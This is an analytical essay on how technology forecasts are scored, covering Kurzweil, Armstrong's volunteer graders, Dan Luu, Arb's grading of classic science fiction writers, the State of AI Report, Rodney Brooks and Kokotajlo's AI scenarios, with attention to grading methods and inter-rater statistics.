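Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. The 86% that his supporters quote combines the first two groups. The 12 "essentially correct" predictions had not come true by the end of 2009, but Kurzweil expected them to within a few years. He argued that this was good enough because the book dated its predictions by decade.

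Kurzweil also read his own words broadly. The book said computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He counted any computerised device that serves an individual as a personal computer. He judged that a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye had come true because some existed and a few US Army units used them.

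Reading a prediction broadly enough to count it as correct can turn it into a description of what already existed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* illustrates this with a later prediction, Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If a smartphone counts as a computer that has disappeared, the prediction had already come true when he made it, since BlackBerry and Treo phones came out in 2002.

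### The same predictions, graded by volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online. Armstrong (2013) explains in *Assessing Kurzweil* that he first graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 himself, chosen at random. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. Nine people graded the predictions, which he had divided into 172 statements, as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their 531 grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false.

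Armstrong's instructions to graders, published in a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, were lenient about dates and strict about wording. Graders were to allow two extra years, until 2011, and to assume that a statement was about the United States unless it named another place. They were to count trivial statements in full and give ambiguous ones no benefit of the doubt. They were also to ask what a reader in 1999 would have taken the words to mean. One test was whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction.

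A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, graded 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. They could choose which statements to grade, but together they covered all except one, so their choices can't explain the gap between the two groups. The change of graders could have mattered, as could their instructions, which left out a rule about judging each statement separately from its neighbours. The first group gave only about three grades per statement and the second barely more than one, so a few strict or generous graders could also have moved the totals a long way.

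### The 2019 predictions

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of the 46 volunteers who signed up, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. More than half of the 3,078 grades were "false", and 12% were "true".

He also published the average and standard deviation of the grades for each statement. The standard deviation averaged 0.97 across the statements. It would be zero if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over all five options, and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false".

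Graders agreed perfectly on five statements and marked them all false. One was "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing". A grader who had never tried virtual reality could reject that, because "widely" and "fully" make the claim so strong. The other four were also about virtual reality or projected images of people, so all five misses came from slow progress in one group of technologies.

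Graders disagreed most about a statement that computation "in general is everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer "is rarely an issue". The standard deviation was 1.7, and a figure above 1.4 means that the grades clustered towards the two ends of the scale. Most graders apparently thought the answer was clear but disagreed about what it was. Someone picturing an American undergraduate with a phone would say "true", while someone picturing a child in a poor household or a poor country would say "false". Armstrong had told graders which country to assume in 2013, but in 2020 he didn't, and asked them to use their intuition where the wording was ambiguous.

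Another statement, "It is now fully recognized that the brain comprises many specialized regions", drew the most "cannot decide" answers. Anatomists knew this long before 1999. Kurzweil wrote the chapter in the voice of someone living in 2019, and he seems to have included the sentence to introduce the ones that follow. A grader could call it true or refuse to treat it as a prediction, but the scale had no option for refusing. "Cannot decide" therefore covered claims that were too vague, claims that were not forecasts and claims the grader knew nothing about. With separate codes, Armstrong could have distinguished these cases.

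### Dan Luu's 7%

In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, reviewed the futurists on a Wikipedia list to find out which ways of making predictions work. Several were too vague to score, or wrote mostly about dates still far off. The physicist Michio Kaku was right on 3% of the predictions in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon was right on 10% of his. Kurzweil was right on four of 59 predictions, or 7%. Counting three borderline cases that Luu left out as correct would raise this to seven of 62, or 11%.

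Luu took his 59 predictions from Wikipedia's summary of several of Kurzweil's books, rather than using the 147 that Kurzweil had graded. The predictions had dates from 1985 to 2019, and Luu chose the summary because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited it in support of the 86%. He gave no credit for predictions that came true late or were only partly right. He marked "People use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books" as wrong because he judged that only the books were right. He excluded predictions he considered undefined, and a few whose answers he didn't know and thought not worth looking up when the hit rate was already so low.

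Some of the disagreement with Kurzweil is about what counts as a prediction coming true. Kurzweil and Luu both knew that soldiers or pilots wore displays in front of their eyes. Kurzweil took this as proof that such displays were in use. Luu replied that pilots already had them in 1999, so such specialised use could not fulfil a prediction about the future. Kurzweil also defended his prediction about telephones that translate speech by pointing to apps that went on sale in 2009, but Luu dismissed the technology of the time as "basically hopeless".

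Luu says he graded predictions as written, but he wasn't consistent. He marked the prediction that people could give spoken commands to computers in 2009 as correct, although he thought it failed in spirit. He marked one about computers making their own art and music as wrong because it was "not even close in spirit", although he thought it might be technically true. He also graded Wikipedia's wording rather than the book's. One item reads "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use", and he marked it wrong for 2019 because of the "and". Neural networks were in wide use by then, so partial credit would have helped Kurzweil. The sentence in the book is harder to satisfy, since it says most of the world's computing is devoted to the two techniques.

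Strict grading does not give everyone a score near zero. The programmer Steve Yegge got four and a half out of nine for predictions he made in 2004, and would have got seven or eight if Luu had accepted claims that were roughly right. Yegge thought even the stricter marks were too generous. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. But Luu picked these two from memory because they had good records, and Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims. Yegge's score also has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points because it is based on only nine predictions.

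### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

A more favourable review appeared a few months before Luu's. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked whether people who think about the distant future are usually wrong, as sceptics of his views on AI had argued. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, worked with the consultancy Arb Research to grade the "Big Three" science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They are famous for their fiction, so he was not choosing them for having made correct predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and hired contractors to help grade the predictions.

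Each prediction was marked unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Arb also rated how difficult it had been, from 1 (already generally known) through 2 (expert consensus), 3 (speculative but on trend) and 4 (above trend, or oddly detailed) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the middle group | Hit rate if the middle group is wrong | Right among difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
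|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

The last column also leaves out the middle group. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He thought Heinlein's record was bad. The 12-point gap between their overall hit rates is weak evidence of a difference, since a gap that size on records this short could easily be luck. Their results on the difficult predictions are much stronger evidence.

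Luu objects that near misses count as misses and that Karnofsky was wrong to leave them out. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, so Luu's hit rates would fall between the two percentage columns. Luu also thinks some of the "right" answers were never predictions. One said that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which nothing could disprove. Others said only that an existing trend would continue. Even so, he accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists he had graded.

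Arb offered $5 for each cell that a critic persuaded it to change. It had marked as right Heinlein's prediction that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft over a continent. After a reader challenged this, Arb's data collector changed the grade to ambiguous and paid the reader, who still thought the prediction should have been marked wrong. The collector also agreed that most of the predictions were far less precise than modern forecasting questions.

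### Choices that move the score

Splitting compound predictions can raise or lower a hit rate. Suppose a forecaster is right about 70% of individual details and packs three unrelated ones into each prediction. The hit rate is 70% if each detail is graded separately, but 34% if all three must be right. One reader regraded some of the predictions Armstrong had marked and got a hit rate of 10–20%, where Armstrong had more than 50%. The reader thought the main reason was that Armstrong gave a "weakly true" when most of a prediction held up.

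Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also add easy points. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements, and one of his volunteers, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first false and the second true. The passage therefore scored 50%, although its only interesting claim was wrong. But if three statements depend on a fourth, splitting them turns one error into four. Graders should settle the list of statements before anyone sees a grade, and should report, beside the ordinary total, one that counts each group of dependent statements once.

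Late predictions are also hard to score. A prediction that comes true in 2011 instead of 2009 is more useful than one that is still false in 2026, but a grace period chosen after the fact invites favouritism. Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that his predictions usually come true about a decade late, which someone could test by regrading the 2019 list in 2029. Armstrong points out that many of the statements, once true, will stay true, so the score should rise with time for almost any technological optimist. A better method is to record the year each statement came true, so that readers can apply their own grace period. The grader should also note why it came true. For example, Kurzweil expected most teaching to be remote by 2019, and a pandemic made it so for a time in 2020.

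It is harder to decide how much credit obvious predictions deserve, because predictions that came true tend to look obvious in hindsight. The statement with the best average grade in the 2019 exercise was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue". Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 had utopian hopes, but making it hardly required a theory of accelerating technology. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were generally obvious ones, such as the absence of a global economic collapse, and concluded that his bold predictions that failed deserved no leniency. Arb's difficulty scale addresses this problem directly, but its graders assigned the ratings decades after the predictions were made. Arb lowered the rating of one of Clarke's predictions from 4 to 3 after Karnofsky had drafted his article, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

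Opinions from the time would be better evidence. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book at school when it came out and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen such copies would give a baseline. Another reader suggested using a 1998 book of predictions by a self-described psychic as a control group. This could work because the psychic's book also makes predictions about computers for specific dates, so the same graders could mark both.

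None of these exercises hid the author's name from the graders. Luu distrusted Armstrong's volunteers because most came from LessWrong, where he thinks readers often endorse claims that are plainly wrong. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a LessWrong post, replies that nearly half of the graders gave their names, and that anyone can read what they have written and judge them. That helps readers assess the graders' competence, but it doesn't remove bias for or against a celebrity. An organiser could mix Kurzweil's statements with others from the same years and remove the names, although some graders would recognise his. Alternatively, one person could establish facts, such as what share of portable devices had keyboards in 2009, without seeing the predictions, and another could compare the predictions with those facts. They would first have to agree whether a camera is a portable computer,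 because Kurzweil counted cameras when he marked his prediction about keyboards correct.

### Combining grades and measuring agreement

Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about how to combine the 2019 grades. Karnofsky used the totals, in which "false" and "weakly false" outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one, and called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement and rounded to the nearest point on the scale. By that method, three of the 105 statements were "true", or 3%, compared with 12% in the totals.

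Luu is right that 12% of grades differs from 12% of statements, but his method makes it very hard for a statement to be rated "true". If seven graders say "true" and one says "false", the average is 1.5, already on the borderline with "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share rated "false". By Luu's count, 32 statements, or 30%, come out as "false", although 52% of the individual grades were "false". The reply on LessWrong uses the most common grade for each statement. Its author checked the statements whose most common grade was "true" and agreed with eight of them, of which perhaps five or six were not trivial.

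Luu also considers the totals meaningless because graders could skip statements, but this matters less than he suggests. The volunteers filled in about 86% of the possible grades, mostly working in a random order, and excluding the four who left gaps didn't change the results to two significant figures. His complaint about the 2009 exercise is stronger, because it had so few graders. If the 2009 graders disagreed with one another as much as the 2019 graders did, the standard error of a statement's average grade was about 0.56 points in the 2009 exercise and 0.18 in the 2019 exercise.

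The share of statements on which two graders agree is a poor measure of agreement, because graders who mark nearly everything false will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two graders who each mark 80% of statements false and 20% true would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

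Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable for many graders, missing grades and a five-point scale. It can treat "true" against "false" as a worse disagreement than "true" against "weakly true". If the distances between grades are squared, alpha is roughly one minus the variance of the grades within each statement divided by the variance of all the grades. Armstrong's figures imply about 0.94 or more for the first variance and 2.1 for the second, so alpha was at most about 0.56. Researchers who code texts usually want 0.8. One volunteer's grade for a statement was therefore not very reliable, although the average of 29 was much steadier.

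Averaging can't remove a mistake that most graders share. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that the volunteer graders might not know how far the latest technology had spread, and that Kurzweil might overestimate it. He proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds. If they did, the dispute was about facts, but if they still disagreed, it was probably about what words such as "common" mean. In that case, the fairest report would give a hit rate for each reading.

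## The State of AI Report and Rodney Brooks: forecasters who grade themselves

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 once, a decade after he made them, but two other forecasters grade theirs every year and publish the results. Nathan Benaich, who founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, edits the firm's annual *State of AI Report*. Each edition since 2018 has ended with a short list of predictions for the next twelve months. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, published one long list of predictions in 2018 and reviews it each January.

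### Sixty-nine predictions with a year to run

The State of AI Report aims to give every prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later it marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial means the prediction was roughly right but failed a specific condition, for instance because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. By the 2026 edition it had graded 69 predictions, according to its accuracy page (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

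| Year of prediction | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
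| **All** | **69** | **33** | **13** | **23** | **48%** | **57%** |

With 69 predictions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the authors' underlying hit rate could be anywhere from roughly 36% to 60%. The drop from 67% to 20% is based on only 16 predictions, and the eight yearly rates vary no more than we would expect if the authors had a 48% chance of being right every year.

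The number of partials is harder to attribute to chance. Half of the 2025 predictions ended as partials, compared with eight of the previous 59, and chance would produce that many only about 2% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, since nobody would have tested the number if it had not stood out. The wording of the predictions probably explains the increase. Four of the five partials combined two events, such as a film winning "major audience praise" and also provoking a backlash, and one could happen without the other.

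In July 2026 the authors concluded that they had a better record on technology and the companies developing it than on deals and government decisions. Their table covered 57 of the 59 predictions graded by then, omitting one about software tools and one about university degrees. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the topic and grade of every prediction, so a reader can bring the count up to date:

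| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
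| Tools and talent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Research and industry predictions together have 17 hits in 29, while those on policy, geopolitics and investment have six in 18. Luck would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten, so the authors may be right, but their record doesn't establish it. The results for single topics are even less conclusive. Investment has one hit in four, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 81% for its hit rate. That result also depends on how the authors labelled their predictions, because they filed one about investment in humanoid robots under industry and one about funding for military AI start-ups under geopolitics.

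### Is a coin flip the right opponent?

The State of AI Report rejects a coin flip as the benchmark for its 48%. It argues that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, and that predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". The report is right that 50% has no special status here, but answering "no" to all 69 predictions would have scored only 52%, counting partials as failures. If every event had had a 20% chance, about 14 hits would have been expected, and 33 would be extremely unlikely. Many of the events probably had a better chance than that.

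Metaculus users provided an outside estimate for one year. In *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true*, deKlik (2020) asked how many of that year's eight predictions the report's authors would count as correct. Users expected about four, or a 50% chance for the average prediction. The authors counted five, and luck could easily account for the difference.

Intuition is a less reliable guide to how difficult a prediction is. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the report's latest predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", but only two of the ten came true in full.

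A forecaster can also reach a very high hit rate by choosing safer claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. His first prediction in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, carried over from the year before, was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree. The State of AI Report has made a few safe predictions too. It predicted that no self-driving car company would cover more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the leader, Waymo, covered 1.45 million. It also predicted little progress on global AI governance and no serious challenge to the chipmaker NVIDIA. All three predictions were hits, and without them the report's hit rate would be 45%.

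### Checking the authors' marks

*State of AI Report* (Benaich, Hogarth and colleagues, 2022) marked four of the eight 2021 predictions "Yes" and four "No", and those marks have not changed since. Two of the "Yes" marks are hard to accept, however.

The first prediction was that small hybrid models would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The authors cited a model that "almost matched" the record, at 89.53% against 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. The second was that agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, would surpass human performance in "large and rich" games with the help of transformers, the design behind today's language models. The authors cited one system that made "progress in this direction" without reinforcement learning and another that solved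 tasks in Atari games. Both predictions failed a specific condition, so they were partials at best under the authors' own definition. The authors gave a 2019 prediction only a partial for a smaller shortfall, when they counted about four new start-ups in quantum machine learning instead of five.

Two 2023 predictions scored as hits have similar problems. One was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. As evidence, the report cites a song that it says "already did this" and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The other prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. A year later, the report broadened this to "acquires or builds" and marked it a hit without naming an acquisition. The report's accuracy page includes a promise never to edit the original wording, but the scorecard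 uses the broader version, with a note disclosing the change.

Moving all four to partial would lower the hit rate to 42% and the half-credit figure to 54%. But some marks were harsh. The State of AI Report predicted in 2022 that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with a company pursuing AGI, and its authors gave themselves only a partial because NVIDIA had invested in several such companies.

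They have also given half credit to forecasts that were still open. One of the 2025 predictions said that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026. They published their verdict on 8 October, weeks before the vote, and chose "partial" because nobody yet knew the results. They then listed the prediction first in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. They commented "Not yet, but there's still time" on an earlier prediction, about an investigation into the misuse of AI during the 2024 election campaign, and gave it half a point too.

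Benaich and colleagues have been strict about late predictions. In 2022 they looked again at five old misses and decided that four had since come true and one had "sort of" come true, but the scorecard still counts all five as misses. Using the later marks would raise the hit rate to 54%. They say their misses are more often wrong about timing than about direction, and the 2022 review supports this, since the predictions from 2018 to 2020 had produced only seven misses in all. One of the four late successes is questionable, however. They counted the collapse of NVIDIA's purchase of Arm as a government blocking the takeover of a machine learning company, but Arm designs chips, and the companies called off the deal themselves, citing regulatory obstacles.

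The current scorecard seems to include every prediction the State of AI Report has made. It lists 78, of which 69 have grades and nine are open, and its eight predictions for 2021 are the same eight that Benaich and colleagues reviewed in 2022. But it omits some caveats. The State of AI Report (2021) supported a prediction about the first ten-trillion-parameter model by citing Microsoft's demonstration that it could train even larger models, but noted that these might not learn any better than existing ones. The scorecard leaves out the second point.

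One of the nine open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It sets no threshold, so the authors will have to decide next year what counts as fulfilling it.

### Brooks's 32-year promise

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstrations. His predictions cover cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them 32 times, every 1 January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

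Each prediction has at least one date, written in a simple code. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which Brooks defines as not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, and a few have separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product. Brooks (2020) explains that he colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. A NET date can turn green simply because the event hasn't happened by then. He uses a paler blue for NET dates that were right but look too optimistic years later, because the event still hasn't happened.

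Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, brought the record up to the middle of 2026 and settled seven dates early. His tables contain 53 dates. In the count below, "went against him" and "disputed" follow his written comments:

| Topic | Dates | Settled | Went against him | Disputed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 19 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Robotics and AI | 20 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
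| Spaceflight | 14 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **All** | **53** | **34** | **4** | **1** | **19** |

Brooks was too optimistic in three of the four failed predictions. He expected two companies to have launched people into orbit from the United States by 2022, weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and a conversational agent with long-term memory on the market in 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) called the fourth "hot headed". It was apparently his prediction that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories about the end of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most modern AI.

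Brooks's record of 29 or 30 out of 34 is far better than 48%, but he was much better at predicting what would not happen yet than at predicting when something would happen. He was right on 24 of the 25 settled NET and NIML dates, and the other is the disputed one. Of his eight settled predictions that something would happen by a given date, only four were right. (This leaves out "BY 2017", which had already passed when he published.) If the dates were independent, a contrast this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

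Saying "not yet" to everything would have earned the same 24 green marks, but in 2018 it was unfashionable to say that about self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that major executives and others had made by 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them had come due and none had come true. Several of his own 24 successes depend on the same question, whether cars can drive themselves, so they carry less information than 24 unrelated ones would.

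The disputed date is for Brooks's prediction that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He argues that it isn't what people expected in 2018, because remote workers give instructions to cars that get stuck. Brooks calls this sort of verdict "hemming and hawing" and no longer lists the date as open.

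Brooks had written down his definition well beforehand, in a comment dated January 2019 that said truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". People can still argue about whether a worker who tells a car to ignore a dead traffic light is operating it. In 2026 Brooks accepted Waymo's kind of service for a related prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. The looser definition did not hurt that prediction, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026.

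He was more generous to himself about the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, which he expected between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing, although he also describes them as built on top of deep networks. His scorecards also give inconsistent dates for the first restricted driverless taxi service. Those for 2020 and 2021 have "NET 2022", but *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) and later versions have "NET 2021". This looks like a copying error, because he declared the prediction correct on 1 January 2022, and it doesn't affect the verdict.

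In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, Brooks (2025) announced that he would change his rules, with few dates left to check. He has since retired the long tables and added five predictions for the decade to 2036. The new predictions are much harder to grade. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", but allows that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic.

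### Marking your own work

Self-grading has two advantages. The first is that forecasters know what they meant. When Brooks wrote "flying car" in 2018, he meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and also fly, but companies now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels. An outsider grading the prediction in 2036 might accept one. Armstrong's volunteers had a similar problem, because they had to guess what Kurzweil meant. The second advantage is that the grading gets done, since probably no one else would follow 53 dates for 32 years without being paid.

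But an author who knows what a prediction meant can also reinterpret it after seeing the result, and readers cannot check. The incentive to claim hits also varies between authors. Air Street's business benefits if investors and founders think its authors predict well, and most of their doubtful marks are in their own favour. Brooks's message is that technology arrives more slowly than enthusiasts believe, so a "too optimistic" mark loses him a point but supports the message, whereas a "too pessimistic" one undermines it. He also runs a company whose wheeled warehouse robots compete for attention with the humanoid ones he criticises. These incentives may be why he denied himself a point on the conversational agent that a chatbot enthusiast might have given him. He accepted that ChatGPT did not fall into recognisable patterns, but ruled that it lacked the long-term memory he had specified.

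Brooks has at least been consistent in rejecting excuses. In 2021 he refused to let other forecasters blame Covid for missed deadlines, because optimists fail to allow for unexpected events. When the rocket company Blue Origin suspended its tourist flights in 2026 to work on a Moon landing, he marked his own prediction wrong.

The most useful safeguard is to publish the original wording and the evidence beside every mark. Both forecasters do this, so readers can find the doubtful marks described above without new research. The AI Futures Project did the same in a public spreadsheet when it graded its *AI 2027* scenario. It also helps to write definitions down early, as Brooks's 2019 comment shows, and to wait for the deadline before grading. An outside judge could settle the borderline cases quickly. The State of AI Report's 13 partials and perhaps four or five doubtful hits would take an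 afternoon.

Some self-graders now ask AI models for a second opinion. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt prints marks out of ten from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beside his own. For a prediction that keeping a character's appearance consistent across AI images would become trivial, the models gave 7, 8 and 9. Taylor-Watt gave 8 and said he agreed with Claude. The models' reasons are useful to readers, but a grader who sees their marks before choosing his own can pick the one he likes, so he should write his own down first.

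Metaculus's question about the 2020 predictions instead recorded how hard outsiders thought they were before the authors graded them. It could not show how confident the authors themselves were. Neither the report nor Brooks attaches probabilities to predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for either. For the same reason, the argument about Waymo affects Brooks's record equally whether he was 55% or 99% sure in 2018.

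## What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027: grading a scenario

A scenario describes one possible future as a story, usually year by year, and rarely includes probabilities for the events in it. Grading the whole story as true or false would be pointless. If a scenario made 35 unrelated claims and each had a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of all of them coming true would be only about one in 40. Graders have instead counted how many individual claims were correct, or estimated how far the real world has progressed through the story.

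Graders have tried both methods on the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

### Thirty-five claims from a 2021 essay

*What 2026 Looks Like* has a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. In 2025 Jonny Spicer listed everything in the first three sections that he could reasonably call a prediction, then graded each one for correctness and difficulty on the scales Arb had used for the science fiction writers.

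| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
| **All grades** | **9** | **10** | **16** | **35** |

The hit rate is 54%, or 67% with half credit for the partly correct claims, and the margin of error is about 17 points. The rate fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future, but with so few claims, luck could easily explain the drop.

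The last column of the table is recalculated because Spicer's own total row has 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33 instead of 35. His average correctness is 1.43 out of 2, while the yearly figures give 1.34. He changed several grades after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and probably didn't update all the totals. An earlier version with 21 correct, 8 partly correct and 6 wrong would have averaged 1.43.

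Spicer had to decide which sentences were predictions. He counted "The hype is building" as one. He also counted another sentence as a single prediction, even though it covered the size, cost and training time of the largest models and the share of NVIDIA's chips they would use. A language model he was trying out as a grader found two predictions he had missed.

Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. One of the predictions that impressed him most was that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. As evidence he cited a model trained with less than a tenth of that, which doesn't support his grade. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵, would have been a better example, and it does support the grade.

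Spicer also multiplied each prediction's correctness (0 to 2) by its difficulty (1 to 5) and averaged the results. Kokotajlo got 3.37 and Isaac Asimov 2.50, although Spicer warned that the comparison was unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. Another problem is that a wrong prediction scores zero whatever its difficulty, so the formula doesn't penalize bold errors more than cautious ones. Someone who makes only the most difficult predictions and gets one in five right averages 2.0, the same as someone who makes only obvious predictions and gets them all right.

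### The author marks the essay

Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" but didn't score them. The successes included the predictions that AI companies' revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup their training costs, and that the United States would restrict China's access to chips, which happened two years earlier than in the essay. Kokotajlo also predicted that by 2025 developers would be less interested in making models bigger than in running them for longer in "bureaucracies", his word for groups of AI agents that pass work to one another.

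He accepted that he was wrong on several other points. New chip factories took longer to build than he expected. He had predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate liberal and conservative systems. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

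Spicer and Collier disagreed about one of the 2024 predictions, that nobody would release a model substantially bigger than those from the year before. Spicer listed it among the most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among those that didn't happen, because companies had trained some bigger models. Both could be right, since the essay never defined "substantially".

Without stated limits, Kokotajlo could also soften a miss. He said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, but later added that it might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone realising. That may be true, but then no evidence available today could count against the prediction. Numbers can be ambiguous too. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he thinks the real figure is already in the billions. His number would be correct as a minimum but too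 low as an estimate.

### The pace multiplier

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors wrote that they had tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, and the story contains many dated numbers. They published their first grades in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded and where Lifland works. They estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, as a multiplier, rather than marking each number right or wrong. A multiplier of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

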